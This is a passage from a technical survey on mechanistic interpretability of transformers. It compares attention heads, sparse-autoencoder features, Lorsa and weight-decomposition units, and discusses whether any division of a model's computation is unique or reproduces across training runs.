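Whether L9H9 does one job therefore depends on the level of description. It copies the right name in both cases but uses different cues to find it. Under the strict definition of reuse, which requires a head to attend by the same rule, L9H9 might not qualify even within a single task.

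Franco and colleagues found something similar in mGPT, a multilingual model, when they translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits used many of the same components in every language. When they grouped the circuits by signals as well as components, the circuits separated first by the order of the names and then, within each order, by language. Comparing only lists of heads would therefore have overstated how much the circuits had in common across languages.

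Many of the signals have no good description. In GPT-2 Small, 63% passed the researchers' test, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The test was also lenient, because a signal passed if a judge model accepted its description reliably more often for the strongest examples than for random text. ACC++ also doesn't trace through MLPs, so if a signal comes from an MLP layer, the trace stops there.

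### Features of a layer's output

Singular directions belong to one head, so they cannot show an operation that several heads perform together. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this limit by treating the layer as a whole. For each token, they joined the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector $z$, before the output matrix mixes them. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite it as

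$$z\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

The directions $d_i$ form a learned dictionary, $b$ is a constant, and all but a few of the strengths $f_i$ are zero on any one token. In GPT-2 Small, an average of 3 to 21 features were active per token, depending on the layer.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced a layer's output with the reconstruction and compared the resulting loss with the loss from setting the output to zero. A perfect reconstruction would score 100%, and one no better than zeroing would score 0%. The layers of GPT-2 Small scored between 76% and 99%, which is reasonable, but the dictionary still misses part of what the layers do. The researchers judged about 80% of a sample of 30 features per layer interpretable. In the one layer of Gemma-2B they tested, an average of 90 features were active, the reconstruction scored 75%, and they could interpret 66% of the sampled features.

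Each feature's direction contains a slice $d_{i,k}$ for every head $k$, so the lengths of the slices give a rough measure of which heads write the feature:

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

The estimate that only about a tenth of the heads in GPT-2 Small do one thing comes from this measure. For each of the 144 heads, the researchers listed the ten features with the largest shares, and they found that the ten features were closely related in only 14 heads.

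This figure could be wrong in either direction. A head may look more varied than it is if the autoencoder learned some misleading features, or if a person looking at ten features misses what they have in common. Conversely, a head with ten closely related features may still have another role. Kissane and colleagues checked one of the other heads, L10H2, without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested two unrelated jobs, copying digits (as in "Image 2/8… Image 5/8") and completing web links. Removing L10H2 affected both tasks more than removing any other head in layer 10. This is good evidence about L10H2, but they did not repeat the test for the other 129 heads.

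The autoencoders also helped to distinguish two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, L5H1 and L5H5, that had seemed redundant. The features of L5H1 mostly involved matches of two or more tokens, so the researchers tested both heads on repeated random tokens. L5H5 put about 70% of its attention on the right token after a one-token match. L5H1 put less than 30% there after a one-token match, but over 70% after longer ones. In natural text with longer matches, changing one token to leave only a one-token match cut L5H1's attention from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's stayed at 0.43. Features of the whole layer strengthened the case for individual heads by revealing a difference in what the two heads do that a standard induction test would have missed.

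Wang and colleagues had found that the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit send a signal about position, but had not worked out what the signal encodes. The autoencoder features suggested that it records whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". To test this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of the two layers that contain induction heads with outputs from prompts that had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions of the repeated name. This preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name. When they instead used prompts that differed only in having "alongside" in place of "and", just 43% remained.

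This fits the signal that ACC++ later found on "Kelly", since the second item in a pair is the one after "and". So two methods with different assumptions both point to the order of names around a conjunction, which a list of important heads does not include.

The main weakness of these autoencoders is that they describe the output of attention layers but don't explain why the layers attend where they do. A feature may show that a layer has detected a repeated name, but another method is needed to explain the query and key computation behind it. The dictionary can also change when the autoencoder is retrained, which matters for any claim that its features are the model's own parts.

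### Thousands of narrow heads

A replacement layer is meant to explain both parts of attention. It takes the same input as the original layer and learns to predict its output, but it has a structure that should be easier to read. In Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which He, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, the new layer has thousands of heads, and each can read only one direction and write only one direction. For head $h$ and token $i$, the calculation is

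$$z_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}^h\,(x_jw_v^h),\qquad \mathrm{output}_i=\sum_{h\in\mathrm{top}\,K}z_i^h\,w_o^h$$

The activation $z_i^h$ is a single number that measures how active the head is. Only the $K$ most active heads contribute to the output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads in each layer, and 64 of them are active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 in each layer, and 128 are active per token. The new layers have eight times as many parameters as the originals.

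These numbers make the heads seem more independent than they are. He and colleagues found that the replacement performed much worse when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions, and thousands of separate full-size QK parts would have taken too much compute. They therefore made groups of heads share a QK part. Lorsa has 96 separate QK parts per layer for Pythia-160M and 256 for Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues acknowledge that each group is almost the same as an ordinary head with a sparsity rule added to its output. If each group counts as one head, the replacement has eight times as many attention patterns as the original, rather than hundreds of times as many.

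Lorsa recovered several known types of head in Pythia-160M, including induction heads, name movers and successor heads (which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday"), usually in narrower versions. One Lorsa head performs induction only when the next token is "you". Two of the model's original induction heads, L5H0 and L5H7, contribute to it almost equally. About 25% of Lorsa heads span more than one original head. He et al. present this as evidence for attention superposition, but it also implies that most Lorsa heads correspond mainly to a single original head.

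The most detailed example comes from arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. On the prompt "36 + 62 =", three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the final position. One responds when the number is between 27 and 43, a second when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads do the same for 62.

In the earlier study of Llama-3-8B, L16H21 fetched the first number and L15H13 fetched the second. If Lorsa is dividing up the work of heads like these, "fetch the first number" summarizes several overlapping clues. The finer description explains how MLP neurons that respond to ranges and final digits could use the result. But heads could still be the right unit, since all three clues come from the same token and serve the same purpose.

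He et al. compared Lorsa heads with sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-160M, using an automated score for how well a language model can explain each unit. In 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. So the heads are about as interpretable as the features, and researchers can also inspect the heads' attention patterns.

Lorsa still has several problems. Most of the heads in the trained replacement are inactive, so much of its capacity goes unused. Its errors also resemble those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer, so both methods may miss the same part of the computation. In early attempts, He and colleagues failed to find Lorsa heads that feed the queries or keys of later ones. Induction depends on that kind of link, so Lorsa has separated induction into narrower behaviours without recovering the two-step mechanism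 behind it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had difficulty training a similar replacement layer, which suggests that the approach is hard to get working.

### Pieces of the weight matrices

Sparse autoencoders and Lorsa both learn to imitate the results of a computation, so there is a risk that they reproduce the output by different means. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead divided up the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of many simple pieces:

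$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. Unlike singular directions, the pieces don't have to be at right angles to each other, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. The pieces and a correction term add up exactly to the original weights.

A second network learns to estimate how much each piece matters for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method partly or wholly removes pieces with low importance, in many different combinations. It chooses some combinations at random and others to change the model's predictions as much as possible, and it penalises any change that results. Further penalties keep the number of important pieces small.

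VPD tests many combinations of removals, which makes it harder to misclassify important pieces as unimportant. If two pieces push a prediction in opposite directions by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, so a simpler test might classify both as unimportant. VPD also tests removing only one of them, which does change the prediction, so it has to count both as important.

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model that they trained on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. The model has six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 were important for a typical token. In the query and key matrices of layer 1, most pieces had weight in every head, and none belonged to only one head.

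On its own, this is weak evidence that computations span several heads. The method treats a layer's query matrix as one object, so every piece can span all the heads. No term in the training objective rewards confining a piece to one head, and small weights in other heads might have no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore examined what some of the pieces do.

Their clearest example is attention to the previous token. By the usual test, L1H1 is the previous-token head, with around 60% of its attention on the token before. But other heads in the layer also attend there to some extent. Two pieces seemed likely to be responsible, a query piece numbered 316 and a key piece numbered 329. They have the largest weights in their matrices and are important for 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. In head $h$, a query piece $q$ and a key piece $k$ add the following to the score between tokens $i$ and $j$:

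$$s^h_{ij}=(x_i\cdot r_q)\,\big(w_q^h\cdot R_{i-j}\,w_k^h\big)\,(x_j\cdot r_k)$$

The two pieces read the directions $r_q$ and $r_k$ from the residual stream, and these directions are the same for every head. The pieces write the vectors $w_q^h$ and $w_k^h$ into the query and key of head $h$. The matrix $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens, which is how this model encodes position.

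Pieces 316 and 329 are active on almost every token, so the outer two factors carry little information about the text. Attention depends mainly on the middle factor, which in L1H1 and several other heads is large when the tokens are close together and weak or negative when they are far apart. These heads therefore attend to recent tokens regardless of what they are.

The researchers tested this by removing query pieces one at a time. Removing piece 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference to the average pattern. In example prompts, deleting only the term that pieces 316 and 329 produce together eliminated the attention to recent tokens. This is much stronger evidence than the distribution of weights, and it shows that listing L1H1 as the previous-token head would leave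 out part of the mechanism. A similar arrangement in GPT-2 Small could explain why removing its best-known previous-token head did so little harm to copying, but nobody has applied this test there.

The pieces, too, can serve more than one purpose. Query piece 316 also works with key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. The single-purpose unit is therefore a pair of pieces, and each piece can belong to several pairs.

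Heads still matter in this account. Bushnaq and colleagues compared what the heads in layer 1 read from the tokens they attend to, and found that their OV parts overlap about as little as random matrices would. This is weak evidence that the heads share a rule for where to attend but copy different information. Some rules are also spread across fewer heads. Query piece 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and together with two key pieces it directs attention to an earlier "it" or "there". Nearly all of this happens in L1H3, with a little in L1H5.

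The decomposition is far from a perfect copy of the model. The original model's loss is 2.71 (lower is better). The decomposition's loss is 2.72 with every piece switched on, but 2.94 with only the pieces that matter for each token, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. An adversary that searches harder for damaging combinations of pieces can also break the decomposition completely, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that total robustness is undesirable. It is also uncertain whether the method would give similar results in a model of ordinary size, with dozens of layers.

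### Comparing the alternatives

Units built into the architecture are sometimes as good as learned ones. Franco and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which roughly means that explaining a behaviour takes about as few neurons as learned features. Researchers can then trace a circuit through the original model's neurons, using gradients to estimate their effects, without training a replacement model. Neurons had a poor reputation as units because many respond to unrelated things across all text, but such a neuron can still be one of only a few that matter on a given prompt.

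The finding does not automatically apply to heads, because a head can write along many directions and a neuron along only one. But it means that an untidy unit is not necessarily a bad one, and that a learned alternative is worth using only if its benefits outweigh the error it introduces.

The table below compares the main options. The figures for faithfulness come from different models and tests, so they do not form a ranking.

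| Unit | Learned or given | Faithfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Given by the architecture | Exact, since the heads add up to the layer's output | Nothing to train, but ablation takes many runs |
| Singular directions, masked for a task | Directions given by the weights, masks learned | Exact with all directions; 70% accuracy instead of 79% with 9% of them (indirect-object task) | Masks to train for each task |
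| Singular directions, traced with ACC++ | Given by the weights | Removing the signals brings the attention weight below a threshold | One run per prompt |
| Attention-output features | Learned | 76–99% of the loss recovered in GPT-2 Small, one layer at a time | One autoencoder to train per layer |
| Lorsa heads | Learned | Approximate, with errors similar to those of sparse autoencoders | A replacement eight times the size of each layer |
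| Pairs of weight pieces (VPD) | Learned | Loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 with only the important pieces | Training on the whole model, here with 67 million parameters |
| MLP neuron | Given by the architecture | Exact, since the neurons add up to the layer's output | Nothing to train, but gradients for each prompt |

Interpretability scores are a poor way to choose among these options because they favour narrow units. A language model can easily describe a unit that performs induction only to predict "you". In a small two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of such features, each for a different token. Each may have a clear description, but together the descriptions leave out the most important fact about induction, that the same rule works for any token. A description of a single induction head can state that rule in far fewer words.

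Learned dictionaries also tend to divide broad features into narrower ones as they get larger. Bushnaq and colleagues tested for this by giving VPD between half and four times its usual number of pieces. The number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of features in two common types of learned MLP replacement grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This is an advantage for VPD, because the researcher's choice of size does not determine how many parts the model appears to have. Heads lack this advantage, since the model's designers choose how many there are.

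## Whether any division is uniquely correct

Even with the number of heads fixed, a layer might produce the same output with the work divided quite differently among them. A list of important heads would then describe one arrangement of the weights rather than the computation itself. Researchers have proved exactly how much the division can vary in a single attention layer without changing the output.

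### What the weights determine

Some changes to the weights clearly make no difference. A layer adds up its heads, so their order does not matter. Each head also works in inner coordinates that no other component reads directly. For any invertible matrix $G$, a researcher can replace $W_V$ with $W_VG$ and $W_O$ with $G^{-1}W_O$, and the two changes cancel:

$$(W_VG)(G^{-1}W_O)=W_VW_O$$

The queries and keys allow the same kind of change. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that no other changes leave the output of multi-head attention the same for every input. Their main conditions are that no two heads in a layer have the same QK part and that the matrices have full rank, so every head uses all its dimensions.

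The proof starts with a layer whose output is always zero. Let $\Omega_h$ be the QK part of head $h$, including the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, and let $B_h$ be its OV part. Suppose that for every input $X$,

$$\sum_h \mathrm{softmax}(X\,\Omega_h X^\top)\,X B_h=0$$

If the $\Omega_h$ are all different, then every $B_h$ must be zero. Heads with different QK parts therefore can't cancel each other out on every input.

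If two layers always give the same output, subtracting one from the other gives a larger layer whose output is always zero. If a head's QK part occurred in only one layer, its OV part would have to be zero, which the rank condition rules out. So every head has a partner in the other layer with the same QK part, and the partners' OV parts must also be equal. The two layers therefore contain the same heads, though their order and inner coordinates may differ.

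The softmax makes this possible because it turns scores into exponentials, and exponentials that grow at different rates cannot cancel everywhere. For example, $ae^{t}+be^{2t}$ is zero for every $t$ only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero. If heads used their raw scores as weights instead, two heads could be replaced with a pair that has QK parts $\Omega_1+\Omega_2$ and $\Omega_1-\Omega_2$ and OV parts $(B_1+B_2)/2$ and $(B_1-B_2)/2$. The output would be identical, as long as the heads had enough dimensions to hold the mixtures, so there would be no basis for calling either pair the real one.

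Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. These rotations come between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so most changes to the inner coordinates no longer cancel. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved that the only remaining freedom is to rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the freedom in the QK part from 16,384 adjustable numbers to 128, while the OV part keeps all 16,384. They also proved that two such layers with the same output must have the same number of heads. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that in grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, the heads in a group must also share any rotation of their value coordinates.

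The remaining freedom to rewrite the weights without changing the model's function limits what researchers can meaningfully measure. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that if a quantity changes under such a rewrite, it is a property of how the model is written down and not of the model. The angle between two queries is one such quantity. Attention patterns and the effects of ablating whole heads stay the same under the changes described here.

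The test also raises a problem for the autoencoders that Kissane and colleagues trained on the heads' concatenated results, before the output matrix is applied. Multiplying one head's $W_V$ by 10 and dividing its $W_O$ by 10 would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but make that head's part of the concatenated vector ten times as large. The autoencoder's training would then give more weight to reconstructing that part, and the head would get a larger share of the features. The estimate that only about a tenth of the heads in GPT-2 Small do one thing relies on those shares. The estimate is not arbitrary, because training settles on particular scales, but it partly reflects differences in scale that have no effect on the model's behaviour.

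These theorems show that, among layers of the same form, a layer's function determines how many heads it has and what each one computes. But an untrained network with random weights also meets the theorems' conditions, so uniqueness is not evidence that a head does a describable job. The theorems also cover only one layer at a time, and Tran and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. Two whole models might therefore compute the same function with different heads.

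### Two heads with the same pattern

The uniqueness proof fails if two heads in a layer have the same QK part. They then have the same attention pattern $A$, and together they add

$$AXB_1+AXB_2=AX(B_1+B_2)$$

to the residual stream. Only the sum of their OV parts matters. Suppose both heads copy the same information with different strengths, so that $B_1=s_1B$ and $B_2=s_2B$. Any two strengths that add up to 3 give the same output, but ablating the heads gives different results.

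| Strength of head 1 | Strength of head 2 | Both heads | Head 1 removed | Head 2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 3 | −2 | 5 |

If the two heads have strengths of 2 and 1, both look important. With strengths of 0 and 3, a search would find only head 2. With 5 and −2, removing head 1 reverses the effect and removing head 2 strengthens it, so head 2 could look harmful. All these ablation results are accurate, even though the three models behave identically when both heads are intact. Different operations can also be moved between the heads. Adding any matrix $C$ to $B_1$ and subtracting it from $B_2$ leaves the output unchanged, provided each head has enough dimensions for its new OV part.

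Exactly equal QK parts occur in only a negligible fraction of all possible weights, so nearly equal patterns are the more practical concern. Suppose the patterns of two heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$, differ only in where they put 1% of their attention. Changing the heads' strengths from 2 and 1 to 0 and 3 then changes the output by $2(A_2-A_1)XB$, which is on the order of 1% of the total. Training therefore barely favours either split, and the random initial weights may determine which one results. The division into heads is still mathematically unique, but the model's behaviour hardly depends on it.

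It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found heads that share a rule for attending to recent tokens. These may be examples, although their patterns are not identical.

### Whether retraining finds the same features

Sparse autoencoders learn their features, so an obvious way to test whether those features are unique is to train an autoencoder again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random initial weights differed.

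Paulo and Belrose compared them with an algorithm that pairs the features of two autoencoders to maximize their average similarity. They ran it once on the directions the features read and once on the directions the features write. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard.

Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared 30% of them. These percentages depend on the method as well as the model. Overlap fell when the autoencoders had more features or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total strength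 of the active features, agreed more across runs than the newer type, which keeps a fixed number of features active.

Many of the unmatched features could still be interpreted. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 in an automated test. Its closest partner in the other autoencoder responded mainly to punctuation and short connecting words. So a clear description of a feature is not evidence that the feature would appear in another autoencoder.

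Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training objective. Yao and colleagues note that the sparsity penalty rules out most ways of mixing the features, leaving only changes to their order and signs. These findings seem to conflict but are compatible. Training can still end at a quite different solution, even though an autoencoder can't freely mix its features without raising its loss.

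Even the best solution may not give a uniquely correct division. Suppose a dictionary has directions for "red", "square" and "red square", and the last is the sum of the other two. An activation that represents a red square then has two sparse descriptions, "red" plus "square" or "red square" alone. Mathematical guarantees of uniqueness require directions that don't overlap too much, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that high overlap is probably unavoidable in language models. Even with a known dictionary, the simple calculation that autoencoders use to choose active features may not find the right ones, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

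### Larger dictionaries and smaller parts

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They defined a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

To test whether the smaller autoencoders' features were complete, the researchers trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some additions made the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction worse because they duplicated features it already had. Others improved it because they carried information it lacked. In the autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, including a feature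 for the phrase "make sure".

To test whether an autoencoder's features can be broken down further, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one. The second autoencoder described each direction using an average of about four of its 2,304 "meta-features". The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, split into science, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the meta-features picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

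This is good evidence that the features have internal structure, but weaker evidence that the meta-features are their parts. The meta-features explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. A model might also store Einstein's direction close to those for "science" and "Germany" because the ideas are related, without building his direction from the other two.

Leask and colleagues also explain why larger dictionaries might contain composite features instead of atomic ones. If a model represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. Because training favours having few active features, a large autoencoder may learn "blue square" as a single feature even if the model represents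 colour and shape separately.

### More consistent dictionaries

In 2026, several groups tested whether training runs disagree as much as they appear to. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one autoencoder, they measured the share of the others that contained a similar direction. This share averaged about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with the 42% in Pythia, because the model, layer and dictionary size differed and the matching rule was looser.

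Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of stable features (those that reappeared) and groups of unstable ones, with four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they are active. Removing the unstable features still had much less effect on both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

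As a group, the unstable features occupied similar subspaces in different runs, so they were not just noise. The autoencoders seemed to learn different directions within a shared region. However, that region's effective dimension was around 60% of the full space, so some overlap between runs would be expected anyway.

Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones as the starting point for a new dictionary. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Others have tried ordering the features by importance or training on text that the model wrote. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) penalises the autoencoder's weights.

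These methods can make a dictionary more useful, but agreement between runs does not show that its features are correct, since a rule that always broke ties in the same way would also produce consistent features. Another approach fine-tunes the language model around a fixed autoencoder, so that the model's activations have to be sparse combinations of features with little overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as a possible way to make the features unique. If it works, though, the features are unique for the fine-tuned model and may not be those of the original.

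### A theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the best argument that true features exist. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features from a dictionary of $M$, with directions that overlap little enough for the active features to be recovered. It also assumes the features combine freely, meaning that every set of $K$ features occurs together and their strengths vary independently.

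Under these assumptions, they proved that any other dictionary needs more than $M$ features to describe every activation using $K$ or fewer at a time, and that no dictionary can describe every activation using fewer than $K$. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ features must sometimes use at least $2K$. Their example is a vocabulary that has one word for "a tree by a sidewalk" but no word for "tree". Describing a tree in a field would take two words, one for the tree by the sidewalk and another to remove the sidewalk.

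The theorem applies only if features combine freely, and in the coloured-shapes example they do not. No shape is both blue and red, so some pairs of features never occur together. The theorem therefore does not rule out the nine-feature dictionary, which uses one active feature where the six-feature dictionary uses two. The disagreement between Leask and colleagues and Peng and colleagues is thus partly about how freely features combine in real models, which researchers could measure. Many combinations probably never occur in ordinary text.

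The theory can be right even though different autoencoders find different features. Peng and colleagues proved that, under further conditions, a dictionary that is too small approximately recovers the most common features in its training data. Larger dictionaries should keep these features and add rarer ones. If a broad feature splits into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, it should eventually reappear.

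They tested these predictions on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variation. In hierarchies of places, species and word prefixes, dictionaries of the two largest sizes were best at recovering both broad and narrow features.

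This seriously challenges the view that features always keep splitting. But the theorem describes exact sums, while real autoencoders reconstruct their inputs with some error. Some agreement may also come from patterns in the text that any reasonable model would preserve. In addition, embedding models are not built to predict the next token, and finding persistent features in their vectors does not show that a model uses those features in later computation.

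### Many circuits for one small network

A circuit might be easier to identify uniquely than a dictionary, because it is a claim about how a computation happens. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked this in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

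They ran every possible circuit without the network's other neurons and connections, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activity. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

The study also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could implement them. A mapping from an algorithm to neurons passed only if changing a value in the algorithm and making the matching change in the neurons always had the same effect on the output. In total, 159 mappings passed, including at least one for each algorithm. So even a causal test could not identify a single algorithm or the neurons that implemented it.

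The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The problem might therefore be less severe in language models, which do many things with the same weights.

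The totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and some circuits may differ only by a connection that has almost no effect. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so many interpretations can fit. In the Pythia models discussed earlier, dozens of different circuits for copying shared one mechanism. Still, perfect accuracy and a causal test did not single out one explanation in a network with six hidden neurons, and nobody has shown that they would in a transformer.

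### Three meanings of "true"

People who ask whether a division is true can mean at least three things: whether it is mathematically unique, whether it is the shortest faithful description of the computation, or whether it is the best for predicting and changing what the model does. These standards can lead to different answers, even in a simple case.

The shortest description of the two heads with the same pattern and strengths of 2 and 1 is a single head with a strength of 3. A researcher needs only this description to predict the intact model's output, but must know that head 1 has a strength of 2 to predict what happens if it is removed. Any two strengths that add up to 3 produce the same output, so there is no mathematically unique division. A disagreement over whether there are "really" one or two heads here would be about which standard to use.

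Which description is shortest also depends on what one counts. For coloured shapes, the nine-feature dictionary uses one active feature instead of two. But if all the combinations are equally common, identifying one takes $\log_2 9 = 2\log_2 3 \approx 3.17$ bits with either dictionary. The six-feature dictionary is smaller, so it gives the shorter total description in bits. Researchers also have to decide how much error a faithful description can have.

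The third standard depends on the purpose. A single feature for "blue square" may be better for detecting blue squares, while separate features for colour and shape are better for changing the colour alone.

### Realists and pragmatists

Realists think that a model's computation has true parts for researchers to discover. Peng and colleagues defend a version of this view for features, but they present it as a theory to test. They say that their uniqueness theorem does not prove that atomic features exist. Olah and colleagues also take a realist view when they speculate that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks.

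Pragmatists judge a division by its usefulness. Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoder features are a useful way to divide activations, rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are less committed to pragmatism as a philosophy, since they are unsure whether canonical units exist and encourage others to look for them by different methods.

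Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a neural network's behavior should have only one correct explanation. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If explanations of neural networks are similar, having several may do no harm. Those who want a single explanation would need stricter tests, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone would be enough, since a slightly larger circuit is not obviously wrong.

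The disagreement affects whether a list of features could be used to rule out a behaviour. Some researchers hope to list every feature in a model and use the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. The list would have to be complete, because a missing feature could be the one that makes the model lie. A pragmatist can use an incomplete list to find and change particular behaviours, but cannot conclude that something is absent from the model because it is absent from the list. If realism is correct, this kind of verification is possible in principle, although current methods could fail to find some of the model's true features.

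### What a short list of heads could support

A short list of important heads does not help show that any division of a transformer is mathematically unique. The theorems on attention apply whether or not any head is important, including in untrained networks. If two heads have nearly the same attention pattern, which one is counted as important can depend on how training happened to divide the computation between them.

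A list of five heads is short, but a description must also be faithful, and the task-specific heads that Bair and colleagues found do not work well on their own. Ablating heads is therefore not enough to show that they give the shortest faithful description. A researcher would also have to add the other components the task needs, then compare the length of the result with that of descriptions based on features or groups of heads.

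The evidence fits the third meaning best. The list of mathematics heads predicted how an intervention would affect a second test that was not used in the search. The division is therefore useful for choosing which heads to remove to damage a model's mathematics. To show that it is the best division, researchers would have to compare it with other units on the same predictions and interventions, and the result might be different if the goal were to correct a calculation instead of preventing it.

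## Comparing heads between training runs of the same model

If a head is a natural component, training should produce it again from different random starting weights. Researchers can check this with seed runs, which train the same architecture on the same data and differ only in their starting weights. This is the easiest test of recurrence to pass, because a head that does not reappear in a seed run is unlikely to appear in a model with a different architecture or different training data.

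### Why head numbers do not carry over

Heads can't be matched between training runs by their position, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping the starting weights of heads 1 and 5 in one layer and repeating the training exactly would produce the same model with those two heads swapped, apart from rounding errors. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small have 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent orders, and the random starting weights determine which one a run ends up with. The finding that head 9 of layer 9 (L9H9) is a name mover therefore applies only to one set of weights and gives no reason to look at L9H9 in a retrained model.

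Layer numbers are more informative because the layers run in sequence. An induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head whose output it uses. In a 12-layer model, the previous-token head and the induction head could still be in layers 2 and 5, layers 4 and 6, or many other pairs.

### Five ways in which heads can correspond

Neuroscientists have a similar problem. They cannot match individual neurons between two animals by number, so they group cells by gene expression, function, timing and connections. Trott followed this example and proposed five ways that heads in different runs could correspond.

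| Respect | Example of a claim about several runs |
|---|---|
| Function | Every run has heads that do X |
| Position | Heads that do X sit about halfway through the layers |
| Development | Heads that do X appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relations | Heads that do X come in the layer after heads that do Y |
| Place in weight space | The weights of heads that do X lie in one particular region |

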